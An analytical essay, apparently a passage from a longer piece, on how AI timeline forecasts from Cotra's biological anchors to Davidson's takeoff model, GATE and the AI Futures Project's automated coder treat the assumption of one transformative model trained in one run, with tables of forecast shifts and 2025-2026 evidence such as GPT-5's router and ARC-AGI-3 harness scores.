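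Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, moved the median earlier, to 2036. In his best guess, he assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years and put more weight on the lifetime, short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors. He also assumed that a transformative model runs on about a third of the brain's computation instead of ten times as much, which makes his model about 30 times smaller than Cotra's. With her exponents, training it takes about 500 times less computation, and this change alone moves the medium-horizon date from 2047 to 2038. Adding his assumptions about algorithms and prices moves it to 2036, matching the median he reported.

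Hobbhahn changed the model size because he disagreed about how efficient AI designs are compared with the brain, but he still assumed one model. A smaller specialised model changes the same terms in the formula, and the six-year shift for ten specialised models with ten backers is a smaller version of his.

The largest shift came from a rerun that kept Cotra's training requirement but changed her forecasts of spending and the price of computation. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put into her model the answers of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Nobody had asked them how much computation the training would need, and their comments suggest they would probably not have accepted her estimate. They expected the cost of the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, starting from $35 million, and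 the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. The median date moved to about 2090. Their most aggressive inputs gave 2065, and their most conservative gave a date after 2100.

Spending growth was the biggest reason for the difference. At the superforecasters' pace, a tenfold increase in spending takes 28 years instead of under seven. Some of their inputs were already out of date by 2023. Their forecasts for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 and for how much computation a dollar would buy were both too low when the comparison appeared.

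In 2022, Cotra also made a large correction of her own, raising her estimate for 2025 from about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the ones she had assumed, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price, and they used about half of a chip's capacity rather than a third. Together, these factors give a nearly tenfold gain, about the same as splitting the cost among ten equally rich developers, but they have nothing to do with what a transformative system looks like.

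Compared with these, splitting the cost and shrinking the models are moderate changes that each move the date by zero to about six years. Changing the horizon moves it by eight to ten years from the medium-horizon anchor and by more than twenty from the long-horizon one, as much as Alexander's changes or Hobbhahn's.

Epoch AI's remark that the anchors matter more than the precise definition is right about the growth threshold, because nobody has to convert that threshold into FLOP. It is less convincing about the one-model requirement, because Cotra used that requirement to choose the anchors and their weights. She made the model nearly brain-sized and expected long horizons because one model had to do everything. A forecaster who drops the requirement but keeps her anchors therefore keeps most of its effect on the dates.

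The same applies to Epoch AI's suggestion that the date for one model is a good proxy for the date for several. If the models split the cost or are somewhat smaller, the proxy is off by a few years, which is less than the gap between Cotra's 2020 and 2022 medians. If they need no long-horizon training, it could be off by a decade or two.

### At the growth rates of 2020 to 2025

All these shifts assume that Cotra's rates are right, but growth turned out to be much faster. In 2025, John Crox compared the forecasts with data from Epoch AI. He looked at effective computation, which is the computation used in the largest training runs multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

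Effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, combining 3.6 times more computation with algorithms 3 times more efficient. Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending growth and prices were close. They hadn't included training runs getting longer, and their biggest miss was algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year when they had expected about 30%.

Alexander traces this to the study of image classifiers. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold between tasks. It is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and fast on hard ones. Cotra had written that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model and expected many readers to change it. She had assumed that a broad task would improve more slowly than a narrow benchmark, so she adjusted the rate in the wrong direction. The largest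 general models improved faster than the narrow classifiers, which also weakens the argument that specialised models would benefit from faster algorithmic progress than a general one.

At 10.7-fold a year, a factor of ten takes just under a year instead of two and a half to four years. The table applies this rate to the cases above, starting from the medium-horizon anchor in every row but the last.

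| Change | Computation saved in the largest bill | Years earlier, Cotra's rates | Years earlier, observed growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer trains ten models with the same total | None | 0 | 0 |
| Ten equally rich developers split the same total | 10-fold | 4 | 1 |
| One developer trains ten models a tenth the size | 6-fold | 3 | 0.8 |
| Ten equally rich developers each train one of those | 63-fold | 6 | 1.7 |
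| Short horizons are enough instead of medium ones | 3,000-fold | 10 | 3.4 |
| Short horizons are enough instead of long ones | 10 million-fold | 24 | 6.8 |

Observed growth may not last, because training runs can't keep getting longer and budgets would reach the spending limit early. Budgets that grew two and a half times a year from $1 billion in 2025 would reach the limit of 1% of output around 2031. From then on, if algorithms still improved threefold each year, a factor of ten would take about 1.6 years, and the last two columns of the table would be closer together. The superforecasters' slow growth has the opposite effect. If algorithmic gains ran out, a factor of ten would take about nine years at their rates for prices and spending, and a specialised system that saved a factor of 100 would arrive nearly two decades earlier.

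Crox put the observed growth rates into Davidson's model, which moved its date for AI that could automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also raised the estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already automate, and the two changes together gave a date of about 2030. The six-year shift from growth rates alone is about what the hand calculation gives for ten specialised models paid for by ten developers at Cotra's rates. A forecaster in 2020 would have gained as much accuracy from a better estimate of growth as from replacing the single model with those ten.

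Alexander goes further and says that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to the dates people now discuss. The hand calculation partly supports him. If algorithms improve threefold a year and everything else is unchanged, the medium-horizon date moves from 2047 to about 2035 or 2036, which is as large a change as replacing medium horizons with short ones.

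He also quotes Hobbhahn's complaint that Cotra treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as single numbers instead of distributions. Distributions would have given more probability to early dates, and would have shown that nobody knew whether a tenfold change in computation moved the date by one year or four. Cotra's probabilities reflect wide uncertainty about how much computation one model needs, but almost none about how quickly that computation becomes affordable.

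If the compute a project can buy grows faster, relaxing the one-model requirement moves the dates by fewer years but shortens the wait by the same proportion. In Cotra's forecast, the largest project can buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which is 7.9 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon requirement and 4.4 below the short-horizon one. At any steady growth rate, replacing the medium-horizon requirement with the short-horizon one therefore cuts the wait by about 44%, whether the wait is 20 years or eight.

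Faster growth in computation doesn't shorten delays that have other causes. A company that needs five years to build training environments needs five years at either growth rate. At Cotra's rates, five years is half the time that short horizons would save, and at the observed rate it is more than they would save. When growth is that fast, the date depends more on whether the data exists than on whether the computation goes into one model or ten.

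## How later forecasts changed the requirement

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, from 15% in 2020, and put the probability by 2050 at 60%. She lists her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first is that she now pictured a "more specific and somewhat lower bar" for what counts as transformative.

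### Automating AI research instead of remote work

In 2020 Cotra imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, and scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought the model would only need to automate most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering, if that made AI progress many times faster. Better AI systems would soon follow and automate science and the rest of the economy.

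In her simplified example, AI developers would take ten years from some starting point to work out how to train a model that can do science. If they had AI systems that made their field progress ten times faster, it would take them about one year.

The lower bar reduces two terms in her training formula. Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so the model can be smaller. AI research also seems to suit short-horizon training. Much of it involves trying small changes to a network's design or training method, and a program can test many of these and keep the ones that work. Training data is also plentiful, including public code, companies' private code and records of what engineers type. Code contains most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind the result.

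Cotra doesn't say how many of the ten years came from the lower bar. Her separate correction to the price of computation gave nearly ten times more FLOP per dollar, which at her 2020 rates accounts for two and a half to four years. This leaves six or seven years for everything else. She also had some weaker reasons to expect later dates, such as how slowly companies were finding commercial uses for language models, so the lower bar and her other reasons to expect earlier dates must together have accounted for slightly more than six or seven years.

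The lower bar probably accounts for much of the change, because the next two reasons on her list depend on it. One is that models might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. The need for such efficiency had been her main argument for long horizons, and her estimate of the horizon fell because she now required less of the model. She had seen little evidence that training for this ability took less compute than before. EfficientZero, a system that had learned to play video games from very little experience, still took a couple of hours per game to learn facts such as which way the paddle moves, which she thought a person would work out in 15 to 60 seconds.

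The other reason is a new anchor, which she calls "GPT-N", for scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. Its data points last about one subjective second, compared with a typical 32 seconds for the short-horizon anchor. That reduces the computation by a factor of about 30, which saves nearly four years at her 2020 rates. She expected developers to do some further training by trial and error, but with far less data than the original run. She had thought of this possibility in 2020, and it seemed more important to her once she had relaxed the requirement.

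By a hand calculation, fully accepting the lower requirement would cut the training computation by a factor of about 190,000 and move the medium-horizon date from 2047 to about 2032. A model a tenth the size takes 63 times less computation to train, and going from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one cuts it by another factor of 3,000. Cotra moved her median by fewer years in total, presumably because she gave the lower requirement only part of the weight and had already put 20% on short horizons.

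But 2032 is the date for the model that speeds up AI research, and the economic impact would come later, from its successors. A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that the delay would be short, because AI research also needs computation for experiments. Recent records on two of the benchmarks Cotra had cited came from fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques and an enormous amount of computing. If labour and computation each make up half of research and can't easily replace each other (an elasticity of substitution of one half), ten times as much labour makes research only 1.8 times as fast. The ten years in her example would then shrink to five and a half, not one.

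Another commenter asked whether small changes to designs and training methods could produce the large efficiency gains needed to move from short-horizon to long-horizon models. On the figures above, the two models are more than five orders of magnitude apart, and better algorithms would have to close most of that gap for the transition to take only a year or so. Cotra expected coding models to take over more and more complex parts of the work, perhaps quite fast, but without a sudden jump.

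Her 2022 estimate therefore keeps the one-model requirement in a weaker form. One model, with its own size, horizon and training cost, still has to speed up AI research. But the economic transformation now comes from a series of models, each with its own training run. The date depends mainly on when someone can afford to train the model that starts the series, whereas in 2020 it depended on when someone could afford to train the model that transforms the economy.

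### Karnofsky's automation of science

Cotra's earlier picture, in which AI automates science and the extra scientists produce a feedback loop, resembled Karnofsky's picture of PASTA, or Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA is AI, either a single system or a collection of systems, that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

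This definition covers the case that Cotra's calculation left out, in which several models qualify together, such as one that designs experiments, another that writes code and a third that runs laboratory robots. It also specifies the mechanism that would transform the economy, so a forecaster doesn't have to assume that a virtual worker would be enough. The definition is more demanding than the virtual worker because a good deal of science is physical work, but less demanding because the systems don't have to do jobs outside science, such as selling insurance.

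The definition doesn't say how much faster science has to become. AI that sped up discovery by a tenth would plausibly not transform the economy, while AI that sped it up a hundredfold plausibly would. A collection of systems also has no obvious training cost. In Cold Takes' *Are we trending toward transformative AI?*, Karnofsky gives probabilities for "something PASTA-like enough" to count as transformative. This widened the target, but his dates still relied mostly on Cotra's calculation for one model.

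### Davidson's share of tasks

Davidson replaced the single date with a period of transition. In a June 2023 Open Philanthropy report, he asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so new kinds of work that appear later don't change the total.

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, calls the endpoint artificial general intelligence and defines it as AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. It could be one unified system or many systems working together. Judging by this definition alone, he has dropped the one-model requirement.

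The calculation goes in a loop:

1. Estimate the training requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson uses the biological anchors for this, as Cotra did.
2. Set a lower requirement for AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000 times less.
3. For each year, multiply the computation in the largest training run by the efficiency of the algorithms. The result is effective compute, and it determines what share of the tasks AI can do.
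4. Use that share, along with the computation available for running AI and for experiments, to work out how much research on chips and software gets done that year.
5. Convert the research into better algorithms and cheaper computation, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, and repeat for the next year.

Cotra's 2020 forecast had no equivalent of the last two steps. She had extended trends in prices and algorithms instead, and in 2022 she listed this as something she would do differently, citing Davidson's work.

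Under her training formula, a gap of 10,000 would mean that the AI that does 20% of the tasks is about 170 times smaller than the one that does all of them, if both learned from data points of the same length. If both were the same size, the first could learn from data points lasting one second, while the second would need data points lasting nearly three hours.

At the rates Cotra assumed in 2020, a factor of 10,000 takes about ten years. At the rates observed from 2020 to 2025, it takes just under four. The median in Davidson's simulations is about three years, because investment rises and AI does a growing part of the research. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, because the slope is continuous but the descent would still be extremely fast. He adds that Davidson expects significantly superhuman AI within another year.

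Most of the speed-up comes near the end of automation. In the earlier toy example with an elasticity of one half, an unlimited supply of AI labour for a share *a* of research tasks makes research 1/(1 − *a*) times faster, as long as people still do the rest at the old pace. Automating 20% of the tasks makes research 1.25 times faster, automating half makes it 2 times faster, and automating 90% makes it 10 times faster. A few tasks that AI can't do may therefore delay the final stage by more than their share of the work suggests.

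Davidson's approach has an advantage over forecasting a single transformative model because models that couldn't transform the economy alone still affect the forecast. For example, a model that can do 30% of tasks brings forward the arrival of one that can do 60%. This captures part of the gradual path that Karnofsky expected.

In Davidson's calculation, the largest training run still determines what AI can do in any year. Suppose five companies each train a specialised model for a different tenth of the tasks, and each uses a tenth of the computation in the largest run. Together the five models might automate half of all cognitive work, but the calculation would count only what the largest run could do. Davidson also ranks tasks on a single scale of difficulty, by how much effective compute they need, but real tasks differ in other ways, such as whether anyone has recorded examples of people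 doing them.

Davidson lets several systems do the work, but does not assume that they need less computation than one large training run. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, newer data on computation and algorithms move the median forecast from Davidson's model from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### GATE and the return of economic growth

Epoch AI's GATE (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, connects similar components to a model of the whole economy. Its inputs include the cost of computation, the returns to hardware and software research, and the effective compute needed for full automation, for which Epoch AI kept the biological anchors method. Users can change these values and run their own scenarios.

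GATE's automation function works much like Davidson's. Investment pays for computation and research, which raise effective compute and so let AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. Computers then do those tasks alongside people, output increases, and some of the extra output pays for more computation. GATE also calculates how much people would invest at each stage, given what they expect to earn from automation. Adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding very quickly, stop investment from jumping straight to its final level.

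The outputs include the paths of investment, automation and economic growth. This brings back the focus on growth that Cotra had dropped when she replaced the growth threshold with a virtual worker. A forecaster can read off the year in which growth reaches 20% or 30% without first deciding that a particular model would be enough to cause it. If bottlenecks are strong, the forecast may show low growth even when AI does most tasks.

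It also makes the forecast depend more on economic assumptions. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Cotra could ignore, now has a large effect on the outcome, and economists disagree about its value for an economy with advanced AI. With GATE, people can express their doubts about whether a virtual worker would cause tenfold growth as numbers and see how those numbers affect the forecast, but the model doesn't settle the doubts.

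GATE treats the one-model requirement much as Davidson's model does. It does not require a single system to do every task, but effective compute alone still sets the share of tasks that AI can do, and the endpoint still comes from an estimate of what it would take to train AI that can do everything. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE's median parameters give 2034 for artificial general intelligence. Because GATE's training requirement comes from the same anchors as Cotra's, agreement between the two approaches is weak evidence that either has the requirement right.

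### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, kept effective compute but stopped using the brain to estimate how much is needed. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the group argues that benchmark performance had become better evidence, though it thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good track record.

AI Futures Project's main target is narrower than any of the others. In December 2025 the group defined an automated coder as AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build artificial general intelligence. More precisely, the company would code as fast with the AI and no human coders as with human coders and no AI, while using at most 5% of its computation to run the AI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a simpler test, which the company meets once it would rather lay off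 all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

This requirement is close to Cotra's lower bar of 2022, but it covers only coding, which is one part of AI research. Somebody still has to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. The group calls this research taste and models it as a second stage. The coding requirement is easier to observe than tenfold growth or a virtual worker, because a company could tell from its own operations whether it had met the requirement. The requirement also applies to whatever collection of models the company uses.

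At first the group set the requirement by extrapolating time horizons. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. The group extended the trend until it reached a length that seemed long enough for an automated coder. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo used this method to move his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland used it to move his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued a fast trend, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four or four and a half.

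Part of Kokotajlo's change came from lowering his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he reduced that to one year. By August the group considered relying on such a threshold a serious weakness, because nobody knew what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

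*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead, adds two ways of setting the requirement. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they track the excess over 1 and assume it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

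A calculation from August 2026 shows that the result is sensitive to the starting values. The first row uses Kokotajlo's estimates, and the later rows change them to other values that the update mentions.

| Uplift now | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | Autumn 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | Late 2027 |
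| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | Spring 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The uplift of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic employees, and Kokotajlo thinks they probably overestimate it. The uplift of 1.04 is the low end of what METR found in a study, and METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The three-year spread in the table reflects how little anyone knows about the uplift, which companies could in principle measure today.

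Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him roughly the same date. But he chose the parameters for all three, and the authors admit they may have been unconsciously biased toward values that confirmed their existing views. Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered the 70% chance it gave him of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and the nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

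The August version also simulates the training run of the leading AI model. Previously, the simulation assumed that a new algorithm improved the company's AI as soon as researchers found it. The company has to train a model with the algorithm first, and allowing for this makes very fast progress after the automated coder less likely. The training run matters in Cotra's forecast because of its price, and here also because of the time it takes, which dividing the work among several models might reduce.

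The group still calculates everything with effective compute, but with less confidence than Cotra or Davidson had. A note in the August update calls the idea that a single number, training compute, determines capability "increasingly fraught". The interactive version of the model now shows Epoch AI's index of benchmark performance by default, but the model computes that index by rescaling effective compute, so the calculation hasn't changed.

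An automated coder is also much further from an economic transformation than Cotra's virtual worker was. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task, would follow within a year of the automated coder, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. In the remaining 40% of cases, AI companies would no longer need human coders, but the effects on the rest of the economy could take years to appear. Since August 2026 the group has also assumed in its dates that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention. Like Cotra's date for an affordable training run, these dates leave out delays unrelated to whether the technology works.

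### Cotra's later milestones

By 2026 Cotra had moved further from the single model, partly because people used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) so loosely. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a panel whose members expected AI to match the best human experts at everything within five years, yet also expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When she questioned them, they said that in a sense AGI already existed. Futurists, she said, had earlier used the term to mean something very extreme.

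In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone that would be harder to reinterpret: a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without human beings. She thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. Such a population would have to keep its own power stations and chip factories running, so the milestone includes the physical work that the virtual worker left out. It does not require a single model that can do every job, just as a human economy does not require a single person who can.

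Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 separate milestones that her 2020 report had combined. A summary of her January predictions on Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, gives a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated during the year, 5% for AI better than top human experts, and 2.5% for self-sufficient AI, which would have to run an economy alone. In 2022 she had given about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2026, using a threshold close to the first of these milestones.

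Within weeks, she said in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), written after she had joined METR, that her January predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative. She based this on measured time horizons for software tasks, which didn't exist when she based her 2020 forecast on the brain. Self-sufficient AI has no comparable measurement yet, and no training requirement from which to calculate a date.

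## What "one model, one training run" describes in 2026

Cotra based her single transformative model on GPT-3, a large network that OpenAI trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. GPT-3's training computation went into that one task. Developers now put a leading model through several kinds of training, and many models also use extra computation each time they answer.

### The stages of training

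GPT-3's kind of training is now called pretraining, and whatever the developer does to the model afterwards is called post-training. For chatbots, this used to mean mainly rewarding answers that people rated highly, much like the last step in Cotra's customer service example. A large part of it is now reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a good score more likely. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

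Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used to take about 100 times more computation to pretrain than to post-train. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more computation effectively in post-training. Tripling post-training computation then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining computation, which cost far more. The best scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark performance also began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. But the change came some months before the new post-training methods, so they can't be the whole explanation.

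The reinforcement learning stage affects the effective horizon length, the term in Cotra's formula that she was least sure of. Pretraining gives feedback after every token, while a hard problem may give none until the model has finished a long piece of reasoning. If reinforcement learning grows until it uses as much computation as pretraining, total computation doubles, and so does the average horizon in Cotra's formula, roughly. That is a small change compared with the factor of 1,000 between her short and medium horizons. Models up to 2025 therefore seem to have gained their abilities at close to her shortest horizons. None of those models was transformative, though, and the skills they lacked may be the ones that she expected to need year-long tasks.

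Developers can also use one model to train another. In distillation, they train a small model, which is faster and cheaper to run, to imitate a larger one. A larger model can also generate training data for a smaller one.

Some of the computation that improves an answer happens after training. OpenAI offers a "pro" version of GPT-5's reasoning model, which is the same model set to use parallel computation while it answers. This adds no training computation, but it reduces the number of copies that a given set of computers can run. If every task took ten parallel attempts, the 100 billion copies that Cotra's medium-horizon run leaves room for would do the work of 10 billion.

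### What GPT-5 cost

Before GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training computation about 100-fold with each numbered GPT generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that on this trend GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, which is Cotra's unadjusted median for the lifetime anchor. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training computation than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts are uncertain.

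Epoch AI illustrates the reason with round numbers. With the older methods, a developer might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the newer ones, $2 million of post-training gives the same performance after $20 million of pretraining. The last row below adds a hypothetical case to Epoch AI's figures, in which the cheaper model is trained partly on data generated by the more expensive one.

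| What the bill includes | Older methods | Newer methods, equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $200 million | $20 million |
| Post-training | $2 million | $2 million |
| Final run in total | $202 million | $22 million |
| Final run, plus the larger model that wrote the data | Not applicable | $224 million |

These amounts are for illustration only, and in a footnote Epoch AI suggests that GPT-4.5 really cost somewhat less than $500 million.

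Epoch AI asks whether the training computation of a small model should include that of a larger model that generated its data, and leaves the question open. For Cotra's purpose, the answer depends on what the developer already has. A company that trained the large model last year has to spend only another $22 million, but a newcomer has to spend $224 million or buy the data from someone else. The cost should therefore include every earlier model that the project needs and the developer hasn't yet paid for.

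Experiments use much more computation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments, not to training runs or serving users. Using projections reported by The Information, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It concludes that GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less.

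Cotra assumed a budget of $1 billion for the largest project in 2025. If this means the final training run, she was fairly close, since Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. If it means all of a company's research computation, she was too low by a factor of nine. At her growth rates, a ninefold increase takes about two and a half years.

The correction could go in either direction. A company that could put its whole research budget into one run could afford a transformative model sooner than Cotra calculated. But a company with OpenAI's research budget and a final run like Grok 4's would spend about $17 on other research computation for every dollar on the run. If a transformative model needed that much supporting work, a budget that covered only its final run would be far too small. This ambiguity is small compared with the 22 orders of magnitude in Cotra's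 distribution, but it is as large as some of the shifts from replacing one model with ten.

OpenAI could presumably have paid for a larger GPT-5, but Epoch AI thinks it didn't train one because it wasn't yet ready to post-train a model of that size well. That would have needed more good practice problems than OpenAI had, and more experiments, which take longer and cost more on a large model. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been beating its models at coding. Transformer quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as "a big disaster".

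It also weakens the link between the largest run and the best model. Epoch AI says the computation in the largest runs has been growing fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have grown about 56-fold in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Yet most leading models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's computation. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and didn't clearly beat them. Cotra's calculation allows for better algorithms, but it assumes that the project with the largest budget will be the first to train a transformative model.

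Epoch AI expected the break in the trend to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million post-training bill would reach $2 billion in a year, so the total cost of training would soon have to rise again. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the September 2026 model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. That fits a run with several large stages, but it doesn't show whether GPT-6 used more computation than GPT-4.5.

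A single run also no longer has to happen in one place. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that OpenAI had to train it across several computer clusters because no single one had enough capacity. This is still one project with one budget, and it helps with Filan's worry that a company might be able to pay for a run long before it could finish one.

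### Several models behind a router

GPT-5 was several models when it launched in August 2025. In the system card, OpenAI lists a fast model, a slower reasoning model, a mini version of each, and a smaller "nano" version of the reasoning model for developers. In ChatGPT, a router reads each request and chooses between the fast model and the reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needs and any instruction to think hard. OpenAI keeps training the router on evidence such as when users switch models and whether the answers were right. Once a user reaches the usage limit, the mini versions take over. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes this arrangement as "one unified system".

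Although this looks like a system of several models, the one-model requirement is about what one of them could do alone. Developers could use the reasoning model without the router. OpenAI also applied its safety category of "High" capability in biology and chemistry to the reasoning model by itself, as a precaution. If that model had been able to transform the economy, the ability would have been its own, and the router would only have made it cheaper to use.

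Lower cost could still speed up the growth loop. If a router sent 90% of the work to a model that costs a tenth as much, the total cost would fall to about a fifth of what it was.

The card also matches each GPT-5 model with the older one it succeeded. For example, the fast model followed GPT-4o and the reasoning model followed o3. OpenAI was already selling a family of models, and the router meant ChatGPT users no longer had to pick one for each question. The family's training cost depends on how much of the training its members shared, which OpenAI doesn't explain in the card.

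The company planned to merge these abilities into a single model "in the near future". By September 2026, testers could run GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to maximum. That is at least consistent with the plan, since one model can now work quickly or slowly depending on a setting.

Customers use several models even when they buy from one company. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces estimates based on the bills of companies that use Ramp, a corporate card provider. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of these companies' spending on Anthropic's models, and nine other Claude models accounted for between 0.7% and 8.3% each. The source doesn't identify the remaining 37%. The ten listed models are mostly newer and older, or cheaper and more expensive, versions of a general assistant. They have more in common with GPT-5's family than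 with Karnofsky's picture of narrow systems in different parts of the economy.

### Many copies at work

Anthropic's use of Claude on its own research is closer to what Cotra pictured. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An agent is a model that runs in a loop and takes actions, such as editing a file or starting an experiment, until it finishes a task. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

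*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, an article on the technology news site TNW, summarises three futures that Anthropic has described. In one, AI does much of the development while people still set its direction, and a company of 100 could do the work of an organisation of 100,000.

These agents are good evidence that companies can use general models in large numbers, with each copy working on a different task. They are weaker evidence for the one-model requirement, because Claude is a family of models and Anthropic's figure doesn't show that all the agents ran the same one. The agents also run with other software, including an online monitor that every action passes through before it takes effect and a second system that checks their activity afterwards.

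The number is also small compared with Cotra's. Under her short-horizon anchor, the computers used for the training run could run about 30 million copies of the model, 1,000 times as many as Anthropic had working on that platform. A company whose final run accounts for one-eighteenth of its research computation, as in the comparison with Grok 4, has about 18 times as much computing power available as that run used. With the same ratio, developers of a short-horizon transformative model could run more than 500 million copies. So the worry that a small training run would leave too few virtual workers to change the economy quickly is less serious than it looks from the run alone.

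Developers would still have to take those computers away from experiments and paying customers. A May 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Copying a model's parameters is almost free, but the chips to run another copy may not be available.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026 ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of general intelligence, reported two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore each game to work out its goal and rules, then plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games.

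The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses, the software that shows the model the game state and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results and costs.

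| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

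With the adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Where Astra solved the same game at the same effort level with both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used roughly half as many tokens. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the software mattered more than the model's reasoning effort.

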